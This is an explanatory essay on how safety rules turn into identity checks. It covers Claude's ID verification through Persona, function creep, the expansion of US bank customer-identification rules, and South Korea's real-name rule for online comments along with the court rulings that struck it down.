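# How safety rules turn into identity checks for using AI

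## What an identity check collects and how its use can spread

Identity verification means confirming who a person is, usually by matching a government document to a live photo of their face. Banks do it when someone opens an account. Many governments now also require websites and apps to establish their users' ages, and services often do so with the same documents and software. Lawmakers introduced most of these rules to stop fraud or protect children, but some of the checks were later extended to people or purposes that the original rules never mentioned. AI companies began asking some of their users for government ID in 2025 and 2026. Whether those checks will spread too depends partly on what they collect and who keeps it.

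Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, introduced ID checks in April 2026 for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may be asked for ID when they open "certain capabilities", during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. They then need a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and a phone to take a selfie. Photocopies and digital driver's licences are not accepted. The images of the ID and the selfie go to Persona, an identity vendor (an outside company that runs identity or age checks for many services), and Anthropic does not store them on its own systems.

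### From the document photo to the vendor's record

An identity check first collects a photo of the document, which shows everything printed on the page. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since July 2026, covers the image and the details on it, such as the ID number and date of birth. Some checks also read the passport's chip. Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026), which governs the services where Persona decides how to handle the data, includes chip data that match the printed page.

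The user then takes a selfie and completes a liveness test, which is meant to establish that a living person is in front of the camera, not a printed photo or a recording. In 2019 Persona told the trade outlet Biometric Update (*Persona relaunches privacy and people focussed biometric ID verification*) that users turned their faces in several directions on video, and that software built a 3D reconstruction from the footage to predict whether the face was live. The current test may work differently.

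Software then converts the face on the document and the face in the selfie into templates, which are sets of numbers that describe each face's geometry. It scores how alike the two templates are, and the user passes if the score meets a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more rightful holders whose passport photos are ten years old. EU law puts this kind of biometric data in a special category, with stricter rules than those for names and addresses.

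A good match shows that the document belongs to the person holding the phone, but not that its details are true, so the vendor may consult other sources. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers checks run on a client's instructions, lists government registries, credit bureaus, utility companies, mobile networks and postal address databases as possible sources. The data it lists also include the user's IP address, approximate location, how long they took to finish, and whether they copied and pasted. For identity checks, the possible data extend to previous names, marital status and public social media. In *Wer dein Gesicht scannt, wenn du dich online verifizierst*, written for the German site netzpolitik.org, Vorkul (2026) concludes that Persona's checks go far beyond plain identity control. The policy supports that as a description of what Persona may collect, but Persona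 stresses that no single check requires all of it.

An identity check usually gives the client more than a yes or no. According to Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy*, the client receives a status such as "verified" or "not verified", possibly with supporting signals, and can normally also open what the user submitted. Anthropic can view records on Persona's platform when it needs to, such as to review an appeal, but does not copy or store the images. For age checks on ChatGPT, OpenAI does not see what users share with Persona and learns only what it needs to choose the right version of the product for the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Two checks run by the same vendor can therefore feel identical to the user but give the clients very different amounts of information.

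How long the record lasts also depends on the client. For age checks, Persona deletes everything by default once there is a result, though a client may ask it to keep some data to investigate fraud. For identity checks, the client chooses whether Persona destroys the face scans on completion or within three years of the person's last interaction with Persona, unless the law requires it to keep them longer. Persona keeps other personal data for as long as the client instructs, with no three-year limit. Anthropic sets the period for Claude and doesn't give a figure on its help page.

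While the record exists, a court can order someone to hand it over. Anthropic promises not to share identity data with anyone outside the verification process unless valid legal process requires it, and Persona makes a similar exception for warrants and subpoenas. No company could lawfully make that exception much narrower. The exception makes the retention period matter more than the encryption both companies advertise, because a court can compel a company to produce a record it can decrypt but not one it has deleted.

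### What a service may want to know

Few services need all of this. A service that asks for ID usually wants one of four facts, and each calls for different data.

| Fact | Least data that would establish it | Does a record have to last? |
|---|---|---|
| Age: is the user over 18? | An estimate from a face, or a trusted party's word that the user is over the line | No |
| Uniqueness: does this person already have an account? | A marker that stays the same at every sign-up, such as a face template; no name | Yes, as long as the rule applies |
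| Legal identity: who is this? | A name and date of birth, with a document and proof that it belongs to the user | Only if someone may need to trace the person later |
| Nationality, or a company's ownership | The nationality entry in a passport; for a company, records of who owns it | Depends on the rule; owners can change |

Age can be established in more ways than any other fact about a user. The term "age assurance" covers all of them, from ticking a box, through estimation from a face or from behaviour, to a document check. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (2026), a review of the research literature, found the term "age verification" in 74% of publications, where it referred to several different operations. These methods differ in how much they reveal about the user. Persona says that when it estimates age from a selfie alone, the face scan does not uniquely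 identify anyone, and that it deletes the scan as soon as it has an answer. A document check gives a more certain answer but reveals far more about the user. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates document checks as high in assurance, but notes that the checking party learns the contents of the document, well beyond what it needs to establish age. Document checks also shut out people without an identity document, which German law requires only from the age of 16.

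Cryptographic methods can prove that someone is over 18 without disclosing anything else, but lawmakers have often chosen identity documents instead. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counted 25 US states with active age-verification laws in January 2026, and 16 whose laws explicitly call for government-issued identification.

Checking uniqueness doesn't require a name, but it is the hardest of the four to reconcile with deleting data. To detect a second sign-up, a service must have kept something from the first, and it must compare each new person with everyone already enrolled rather than with a single passport photo. Even if the service keeps very little about each person, it may need to keep it for years.

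Nationality became a practical matter for AI companies in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreign users from two of Anthropic's models. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* speculated that the company's new ID policy might be a way to bring the models back. A passport states nationality, but many driver's licences don't. Anthropic asks organisations for a legal name, an address and a registration number, plus the ID of the person filling in the form. These details identify the business and its representative but don't show who owns the business.

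One passport scan provides everything in the table except ownership. It gives the person's name, date of birth and nationality, along with a document number and a face that can expose a second account. If a website needs only to check whether a visitor is 18 but keeps the scan, it also has the information for the other checks and can add one later with almost no extra work.

### When a new use counts as function creep

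In its plain sense, function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes, people or recipients beyond the original ones. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops thought the term was badly under-examined, given that hundreds of publications use it every year. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defined it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system, meaning what the system is supposed to do, that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The change is transformative because it is a difference in kind, but from the outside it looks like more of the same. This makes it contestable, because people who would have wanted to argue about the change had no opportunity to do so.

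Under this definition, many new uses are not creep. A vendor that improves its liveness test, for example, changes its system but not the system's purpose. Koops distinguishes creep from ordinary innovation by how the change comes about. In a longer abstract, Koops writes that with creep the change is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative". The definition seems to imply that an extension a parliament openly debates and passes is a weaker candidate for creep than a quiet reuse of old records.

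Writers disagree about what counts as function creep. In the United States, states set up prescription databases as a tool for prescribers, and some later passed laws that explicitly gave police access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) treats this as a clear example of function creep. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (2026) reserves the term for reuse without clear legal authority or safeguards, which would probably exclude the prescription laws. The disagreement is partly about words, but whether the reuse is authorized by statute or happens silently matters more in practice, because it affects how people can object. Voters and courts can challenge a statute, but nobody can oppose a silent reuse until it comes to light, and by then it may be routine. Still, openness alone doesn't make an extension harmless, because a patient whose records reach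 a detective loses the same privacy either way.

*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, by Kornweitz, makes a broader objection to the word "creep" itself. It argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so treating each new use as an aberration suggests a degree of control that never existed. European data protection law does try to impose that control through the principle of purpose limitation, which forbids processing personal data in ways incompatible with the purposes for which they were collected. Kornweitz replies that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible, and that police and intelligence mandates can override the principle.

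There is less evidence of actual repurposing than the volume of warnings suggests. "Built for repurposing" is a claim about what can happen, though I expect it to seem plausible to anyone who has read vendor policies. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of writing on surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that discussions of creep, the spread of surveillance to new uses, were largely speculative and relied on older episodes such as the measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

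A system can also become more intrusive while its purpose stays the same. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi, 2022) describes surveillance powers that kept largely the same aim but lost their strict initial limits after officials argued that the limits made the powers ineffective. An ID check whose retention period grew from a day to three years would be a similar case, and someone watching only for new purposes would miss it.

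### Five questions, and when a check becomes infrastructure

Comparing identity checks, or versions of the same check, requires five questions: what is the check for, who must pass it, what data does it collect, who receives that data, and what do people lose if they refuse?

The stated purposes of Claude's identity check are to prevent abuse, enforce Anthropic's usage policies and comply with legal obligations. New laws can broaden the last purpose without any change to its wording. In April the check applied to a small number of cases. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the July policy provides for checks on free and paid consumer accounts but does not cover business plans. By August the help page had a separate procedure for organisations. The check collects the data described above. In June Anthropic wrote that verification data stayed between the user, Persona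 and itself, but by August it had replaced Persona's name in that sentence with "our fraud prevention partners". Few users would notice the new wording, which may be only tidier drafting, but it changes who may receive a passport scan.

The policy refers to users who "choose" to verify, but the technology lawyer Tanya Chib, quoted by PPC Land, objected that it leaves out what happens to those who decline. Under EU law, consent is valid only if refusing carries no penalty. Losing access to a chatbot is a modest loss today, but it would be a larger one if an employer or a university expected everyone to use it.

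An identity check becomes infrastructure once services reuse it, it keeps lasting records, and people have to pass it to go about ordinary activity. The reuse is well under way. Persona works for LinkedIn, Etsy and Roblox as well as for AI companies, and its Wallet product lets a person save one verification and present it to other businesses. According to Bloomberg Government's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors* (2026), dozens of vendors now sell age checks, and many of them started out identifying customers for banks. Some of these vendors, along with Meta, Discord and Snap, back "age keys", credentials that a user would obtain once and show repeatedly.

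Organisations that use the same vendor do not automatically share records, however. Persona gives access to verification data only to the organisation that requested it, and it cannot read a saved Wallet until the user unlocks it. Some checks keep records, while others delete them. The Claude check falls well short of the third condition, because most people can still use Claude without a passport most of the time.

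How far such a condition could reach in AI depends on who controls access. Compute providers rent out compute, the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that people use to train and run AI models. Developers who want a finished model inside their own product often use a model API, an interface for sending requests to a model that its owner hosts. Both arrangements involve an account and a bill, which leaves room for customer verification, a seller's duty or practice of finding out who its customers are. Banks call it KYC, for "know your customer". The developer of an open-weight model has no such opportunity, because anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Only a compute provider could then check the user's identity, and only if the user rents chips rather than owning them.

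## How US banks came to identify every customer

Until 2003, no federal rule required US banks to verify the identity of everyone who opened an account. This requirement grew out of a 1970 law about large amounts of cash. Over five decades, Congress and the Treasury extended that law to more kinds of business and more personal data, and because of inflation it also came to cover transactions of ever smaller real value.

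### From large cash deposits to every account

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to stop people hiding money from the police and the tax authorities. The act let the Treasury order banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, but it didn't set an amount. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. A bank that handled more than that in cash had to file a currency transaction report naming the person involved. Some customers split their deposits to stay under that amount, and in 1987 the Treasury told banks to add up each person's cash transactions over the day.

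In 1992 Congress authorised a second kind of report, the suspicious activity report, which banks began filing in its modern form in 1996. Banks file one when they judge that a transaction, usually of $5,000 or more, may involve a crime, whereas a currency report depends only on the amount. The law forbids banks to tell the customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report.

In December 1998, bank regulators proposed a "Know Your Customer" rule that would have required banks to determine each customer's normal pattern of transactions and watch for departures from it. The regulators received more than 200,000 comments, nearly all opposed, and withdrew the proposal in March 1999.

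In October 2001, in response to the attacks of 11 September, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act. Section 326 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. Since October 2003, the resulting rule has required banks to collect each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number (for US citizens, the Social Security number). Banks must verify these details against documents or databases and keep them for five years after the account closes. The rule has no minimum balance, so it applies even to a student depositing $50. The Commerce Department later modelled a proposed rule for cloud companies on it.

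Another part of the PATRIOT Act, section 314(a), lets investigators ask thousands of institutions at once, through the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), whether they hold an account for a named suspect. This works only because banks know their customers' names. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), investigators made 1,065 such requests that year, of which 58 concerned terrorism and 1,007 money laundering. The statute named both purposes from the start, so the money laundering requests aren't function creep, though the proportions might surprise anyone who remembers the law as a response to terrorism.

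The rules also reached new kinds of business. The PATRIOT Act made anti-money-laundering programmes mandatory for financial institutions, according to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). Money transmitters such as Western Union don't fall under the section 326 rule, but they must run these programmes and identify customers who send $3,000 or more. In 2013 FinCEN published guidance that interpreted the existing definition of money transmitters as covering crypto exchanges, without a new law or regulation. A 2026 proposal would require issuers of stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, to identify their customers. It is listed in *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, kept by NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors.

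In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed to lower the threshold for recording and passing on customers' details from $3,000 to $250 for transfers across the US border, and to apply the requirements to cryptocurrency. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* describes the plan as controversial. The agencies withdrew it in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026), and the threshold remains $3,000.

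### Why investigators rarely need a warrant

Bank records pose more of a privacy problem because the Constitution doesn't require investigators to get a warrant to read them. The Supreme Court held this in United States v. Miller (1976). Federal agents suspected Mitch Miller, a Georgia man, of running an untaxed whiskey distillery. They served two banks with subpoenas, which are demands for documents that, unlike warrants, don't require a judge to find probable cause. The banks gave the agents copies of Miller's cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him.

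Miller argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The Court ruled against him, seven to two. It reasoned that the papers were the banks' own business records, and that Miller had voluntarily given the banks the information and taken the risk that they would pass it on.

Miller also pointed out that the banks kept the copies because the Bank Secrecy Act required them to. This seems his best argument, since it is odd to call a disclosure voluntary when the government requires the record and few people can manage without a bank. But the Court had upheld the record-keeping rules in 1974, and it didn't think this requirement changed anything.

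In 1978 Congress restored some protection with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which generally gives individuals and small partnerships notice, and a chance to object, when a federal agency wants their bank records. The act has many exceptions, and banks must still send the government the reports required by the Bank Secrecy Act, without a subpoena. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend Miller's reasoning to the location records that phone companies hold, but it left the rule for banks in place.

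### How inflation widened the rule

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. Based on US consumer prices, $10,000 in 1970 was worth about $78,500 in 2023 money, or around $85,000 in 2026 money if prices have risen by roughly 3% a year since 2023. GAO counts from 1972, when the Treasury set the threshold, and gets $72,880 for 2023.

GAO calculated that adjusting the $10,000 threshold for inflation since 1972 would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Inflation has therefore extended the reporting rules significantly, without anyone proposing or voting for the change. The policy analyst Nicholas Anthony noted in a comment letter to regulators that $10,000 could once buy two Corvettes, and that the Supreme Court accepted the threshold in the 1970s because such sums were "abnormally large". In the 1974 case, Justice Lewis Powell, who later wrote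 the Miller opinion, warned that a significant extension of the rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

When a threshold stays the same, opponents have no proposed text to attack and no deadline for comments. They had both with the proposals of 1998 and 2020, which regulators withdrew.

Banks collect even more information out of caution. One large bank told GAO that it identifies anyone handing over $500 or more in cash, to be sure of catching transactions that add up to $10,000 in a day, and another representative said many banks do so for every transaction. The report form has also grown to 57 fields. Some, including gender, are officially optional, but FinCEN expects banks to fill them in if they know the answer. Gender is given in 77% of reports, though about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use it.

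Near the Mexican border, the government has directly lowered the threshold for reporting cash transactions. PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* describes an order that made certain money services businesses report cash transactions above $200, and a replacement that raised the threshold to $1,000. PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* says a later version, effective from March to September 2026, required staff to verify the customer's identity and not just write "known customer".

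The national threshold did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026. A Senate bill of October 2025 (Congress.wiki, 2025) would raise it to $30,000, about two-fifths of its 1972 value after adjusting for inflation, and update it every five years. In June 2026, leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) told FinCEN they were "deeply disappointed" that its proposed overhaul of anti-money-laundering programmes left the thresholds unchanged. The committee had already advanced a bill, H.R. 1799, to raise and index them. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that senior Treasury officials might act. The Treasury set the figure by regulation, so it could raise it without Congress.

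### What the reports achieve and what they cost

Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million currency reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, puts the total at more than 28.7 million when smaller categories of report are included, or roughly 78,000 a day.

GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million currency reports filed from 2014 to 2023. That figure may overstate use, because agencies can download reports in bulk without reading them, or understate it, because they can read the key details on a search page without opening the report. The House Financial Services Committee says 4% of suspicious activity reports lead to follow-up inquiries. That figure comes from a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large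 banks.

Yet GAO estimated from a survey that 91% of the same agencies considered currency reports important to investigations or prosecutions. These findings are compatible because investigators use the reports much like a phone book, searching for a suspect's name and ignoring everyone else. Federal, state and local agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of Bank Secrecy Act data in fiscal year 2025. The best argument for collecting reports that nobody reads is that the database would be less useful with most of them missing. But 64% of agencies told GAO that they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead, which suggests that much of the currency data is redundant.

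Defenders often cite how many cases involve a report. According to the IRS, 99% of the 1,394 refund fraud cases its criminal investigators pursued over three years had a report about the main suspect. The FBI linked 5,957 arrests in fiscal year 2025 to such reports. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how often innocent people with similar businesses are reported, and a link doesn't show that the report made a difference.

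The share of cases that start with a report is a better test, though it misses reports that help later. For IRS criminal investigations, that share was 11.7% in fiscal year 2025. According to the Cato Institute's article, all of these began with suspicious activity reports, and a further 9.2% of investigations began with a currency report. But FinCEN's figures show that the 9.2% is a percentage of the investigations that began with a report, so only about 1% of all IRS criminal investigations began with a currency report. The critics' case is therefore stronger than their article suggests.

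Costs are less certain. The House committee's letter cites a figure of $59 billion a year, from a 2023 study that Forrester Consulting carried out for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. The study covers financial crime compliance in general, so identifying customers would account for only part of the total.

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) is the best-known attempt to compare costs with results. Pol compared the roughly $3 billion in criminal money that authorities recover worldwide each year with estimated criminal proceeds of around $3 trillion. By those figures, the system intercepts about 0.1% of the money, and businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recover. Nobody knows how large criminal proceeds are, and records of seizures are patchy, so the percentage could be several times too high or too low. Even if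 recoveries were ten times as large, the share would be only 1%.

A more basic objection is that recovered money is the wrong measure. A criminal who can't safely bank cash may launder less, pay more to do it, or give up on some crimes, and seizure totals don't count any of these effects. Officials from most of the agencies that GAO interviewed said criminals know about currency reports and change their behaviour to avoid triggering one, which exposes them in other ways. In each year from 2019 to 2023, banks reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring, or splitting cash to stay under the reporting threshold. Seizure totals also leave out money returned to victims, such as the $95.5 million that FinCEN's programme for tracing stolen funds helped return in fiscal year 2025.

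I find the deterrence argument plausible, but it rests mostly on officials' beliefs, and people who appear to be structuring aren't always criminals. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined a sample of cases in which the IRS had seized money for structuring, and found that the money came from lawful business in about nine out of ten.

### Customers whom banks drop

A bank that misses a money launderer can be fined heavily. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, including one against TD Bank. A small remittance company or a charity working in a war zone may bring in very little revenue, so for many banks the cheapest response is to close the account or never open it. The industry calls this de-risking.

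GAO's 2018 report on de-risking along the southwest border estimated from a survey that 80% of banks there had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The Charity & Security Network found in 2017 that about two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with financial services, with delayed transfers more common than closed accounts. Neither survey shows how many of the customers who lost accounts were innocent. That is harder to find out because a bank that closes an account after filing a suspicious activity report can't tell the customer about the report.

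### The citizenship question in 2026

In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that an executive order requiring banks to collect citizenship information was "in process" (Bloomberg Law, *Bessent Says Bank Citizenship Proof Order is ‘In Process’*, 2026). Experts warned that millions of people could lose access to a bank account (Miami Herald, *Trump Executive Order Could Debank Millions of Americans*). Banks objected to the expense and paperwork, and Boston 25 News described months of aggressive lobbying against a mandate.

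The banks largely won. The order President Trump signed on 19 May, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026), does not require banks to collect customers' citizenship. But it directs the Treasury to ensure that banks can ask about immigration status and permission to work when other signs of risk warrant it. It also suggests treating an individual taxpayer identification number as a possible warning sign. The IRS issues these numbers to people who owe US tax but can't get a Social Security number, many of them undocumented immigrants.

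An advisory in June encouraged banks to flag signs that a customer might lack legal status. New guidance the same day let banks share information about suspected customers in real time and for more reasons. *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (Sweet, 2026) reported that the administration wanted undocumented workers out of the banking system but presented the measures as a crackdown on fraud and crime. Bessent said the advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers". *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory* (Sanneh, 2026) found that banks, especially smaller ones, were unsure what examiners would now expect. Banks that fear their examiners may therefore treat the advisory's suggestions as mandatory.

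In November FinCEN proposed a rule to carry out the order. It covers the people who own or control a business customer, whom banks have had to identify under a rule written in 2016. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal confirms that banks may ask these owners about immigration status where other risk factors warrant it, and it would bar banks from accepting a taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. Banks would also no longer have to identify the same owners again for every new account. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

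The government never imposed the mandate, but it is starting to use existing identity checks in immigration policy. Whether that counts as function creep in Koops's sense depends on how openly the government acknowledges the change. The November rule comes closer to function creep than the order does. The order is explicit about immigration, but the Treasury's announcement of the rule, as reported in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), mentions only "additional information" that may help banks manage risk.

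Immigration agencies can already search what banks report. Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection are among the five heaviest users of FinCEN's portal, but both also investigate financial crime, and their agreements with FinCEN limit how they may use the data. They can also subpoena the bank's own files. Under Miller, a business owner has no Fourth Amendment claim over those files, and the 1978 privacy act probably wouldn't help because it doesn't protect company accounts. WilmerHale advises banks to be careful, since Congress, the states or a later administration may ask why they collected immigration details and whether any of those details went to immigration enforcement.

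## South Korea's real-name rule for online comments

The US Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping rules for banks in 1974, and those rules kept expanding. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down an identity rule for websites in August 2012, after it had been in force for five years. The South Korean case offers some evidence on whether companies drop identity checks once the law no longer requires them.

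The rule required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. People could still comment under a nickname, as long as the website could connect it to a real person.

### From election forums to most big websites

South Korea first tried a real-name rule for elections. According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, a 2004 amendment to the election law made people submit their resident registration number, a national ID number, before posting on election-related sites. Incumbent politicians worried about how unregulated online speech might affect the results.

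Support for a broader rule grew around 2005, after anonymous posters exposed the identities of several people, whom other users attacked. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, describe one case that began when a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. A witness posted photos of her, and within days strangers had identified her and were asking about her parents. Many people blamed anonymity for such attacks, and in January 2007 parliament amended the act that governs online services.

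The new rule took effect on 27 July 2007. It applied to 1,150 public bodies and 35 companies, according to a ministry announcement in the trade magazine 설비건설. The companies ran portals and user-content sites with at least 300,000 daily users, or news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government revised a decree to lower the threshold to 100,000 daily users for every type of site. The number of private websites under the rule rose from 37 to 153, according to the Constitutional Court of Korea's 2012 judgment, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*.

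Websites could verify people by fax or in person, but they mostly relied on credit rating agencies, which checked details such as the user's name and resident registration number. This check was much weaker than matching a passport to a selfie, because anyone who knew another person's name and number could use them. Websites had to keep the verification data until six months after the post came down, so they could end up keeping it indefinitely if nobody deleted the comment.

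### Whether people behaved better

The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found only a slight improvement. Malicious comments made up 13.9% of messages on internet forums in 2007 and 13.0% in 2008, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without the rule.

To solve that problem, Cho and Kim collected about two million posts, written between 2005 and 2010, from the political forum of a leading portal where people used nicknames. They also collected posts from a newspaper's forum that displayed real names regardless of the law. They counted posts that contained any of 34 swear words and, separately, any of 52 slanderous expressions, such as a vulgar nickname for the president. They compared the periods before and after the rule began with the same periods in 2006. If the rule worked, swearing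 should have fallen on the portal in 2007, but not in 2006, and not much at the newspaper, whose users were already identifiable.

| Share of posts with a swear word | Six months before late July | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Portal, 2007 | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| Portal, 2006 | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Newspaper, 2007 | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Newspaper, 2006 | 6.3% | 5.9% |

(The paper misprints the portal's total for early 2006. Adding up its figures for each group of users gives 5.6%.)

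This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the rule worked, but South Korea's presidential election in December 2007 may also have contributed to it. Monthly posts on the portal more than doubled, from about 18,000 to 44,000. The number of posts containing swearing rose by about a third, although their share of all posts fell. The election can't explain the whole drop in the share, because the share had already fallen from 5.2% to 3.7% in the first 60 days.

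The rule doesn't seem to have made individual users stop swearing. Of 199 portal users who swore in the month before the rule, 32% swore again in the month after, compared with 30% of a similar group in 2006. Some may have sworn less often, which this measure would miss. Cho and Kim also report that heavy users behaved worse after the law and light users better. But their regression compares each group with all the 2006 users, not with equally active ones, so heavy users would probably look worse in any year.

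Cho and Kim found no lasting fall in participation. Monthly posts on the portal dropped by about 10% in the first 60 days and then rose. But only 31% of people who had posted there in the month before the rule posted again in the month after, compared with 37% in 2006. At the newspaper, this share was higher in 2007 than in 2006. Some portal users may have left because of the rule while the election brought in others.

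Cho and Kim acknowledge that they studied only a few sites, and that people who want to hide their identity may choose forums that allow nicknames. They also mention in their footnotes that most large websites already verified people at sign-up, so existing members had nothing new to do in July 2007. The study may therefore show how people react to learning that someone can trace them, more than how they react to a first request for ID.

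### The breach at SK Communications

In July 2011, hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. They took names, usernames, email addresses, phone numbers, passwords and resident registration numbers, though the company had encrypted the passwords and resident numbers, The Korea Times reported at the time. The two sites together had 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people. The company didn't know at first how many users were affected, but *본인확인기관 지정심사 설명회* (2025), a briefing by the Korea Internet & Security Agency, puts the number at 35 million.

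Unlike stolen passwords, resident registration numbers were very hard to change. Other websites also accepted a name and matching number as proof of identity, so anyone who decrypted the numbers could have posed as their owners. The breach therefore weakened the real-name rule as well as users' privacy.

Inside Privacy's *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users* argued that the rule had made the breach worse. This is probably true of Nate, since the rule made websites keep verification data that they might otherwise have deleted. But companies had also collected resident registration numbers for their own reasons. *A Study on the Using Resident Registration Number and Alternatives for RRN*, by Choi, Chung and colleagues, said that companies came to use the numbers habitually and indiscriminately as the internet grew. The regulator also exempted social networks from the posting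 rule, and this exemption probably covered much of Cyworld.

Within weeks the government said it would scrap the rule, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea* (2011). In February 2012 parliament banned most online services from collecting resident registration numbers. The duty to verify people who posted was still in force when the Constitutional Court ruled six months later.

### Why the Constitutional Court struck the rule down

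Three people had challenged the rule after YouTube and two Korean news sites wouldn't let them comment without verification. Media Today, which ran a news site, brought a second case. All the judges who heard the cases found the rule unconstitutional.

They accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, and that identifying people could help. But they thought the state had less intrusive ways to do it. Police could usually trace an offender through an IP address, websites could remove or block a post, and courts could punish the author or award damages afterwards. Someone determined to hide could defeat the real-name check too, by typing in another person's details. (Parliament has since made the penalties after the fact much heavier. Jung (2026), in *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules*, reported that the same act would allow punitive damages against YouTubers with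 more than 100,000 subscribers who display unlawful content.)

The judges also found the rule too broad. It applied all year, whatever a person wanted to say, and they thought it treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no resident registration number couldn't post.

The judges saw little benefit to weigh against these harms. The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts. Cho and Kim's results are more favorable to the rule, but they probably wouldn't have changed the ruling, because they concern swearing rather than defamation and the judges objected to identifying everyone in order to catch a few.

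The judges added that the rule drove users to foreign websites and put Korean companies at a disadvantage. They gave no figures for this, but people could easily get around the rule on YouTube. In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments for users in South Korea rather than verify their identities. Users could get both back by changing their country setting, according to Global Voices.

The regulator argued that the rule preserved anonymity because other readers never saw the names. The judges replied that people often don't know exactly what the law prohibits, so many will choose not to post if they first have to hand over a name and number. The judges also saw a significant risk that users' data would be used beyond its original purpose when websites handed it to investigators.

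### What remained after the ruling

The 2012 ruling covered only private websites, and two similar duties remained in force. One was the election rule, which had come first. During campaigns, news sites still had to verify the real names of people who posted support for or opposition to a party or candidate, and delete posts without a verification mark. The interior ministry and credit companies held the verification data and had to give it to the National Election Commission on request.

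The Constitutional Court struck down the real-name rule for election campaigns on 28 January 2021, in its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). It held that people would censor themselves out of fear of political retaliation, and that the rule rested on "abstract possibilities" of harm, not concrete risks. Three justices dissented because they thought the rule was narrow enough, since it applied only during campaigns and readers saw a mark instead of a name. Hiding names from other readers would not reassure commenters who feared the government.

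Public bodies must still verify people who post on their message boards. The Court upheld this duty in December 2022, in its *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions*. The vote was five to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The majority reasoned that these boards mostly host discussions of public matters and are open to everyone, so their users bear more responsibility. The opposite conclusion seems at least as natural, because someone who criticises a public agency on its own website has an unusually good reason to want anonymity.

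Real-name rules also remain popular. *Controversy brews over online quasi-real name system* (Shin, 2021) reported a November 2020 poll of 1,000 adults in which 80% supported such a rule to prevent malicious comments and 9% opposed it.

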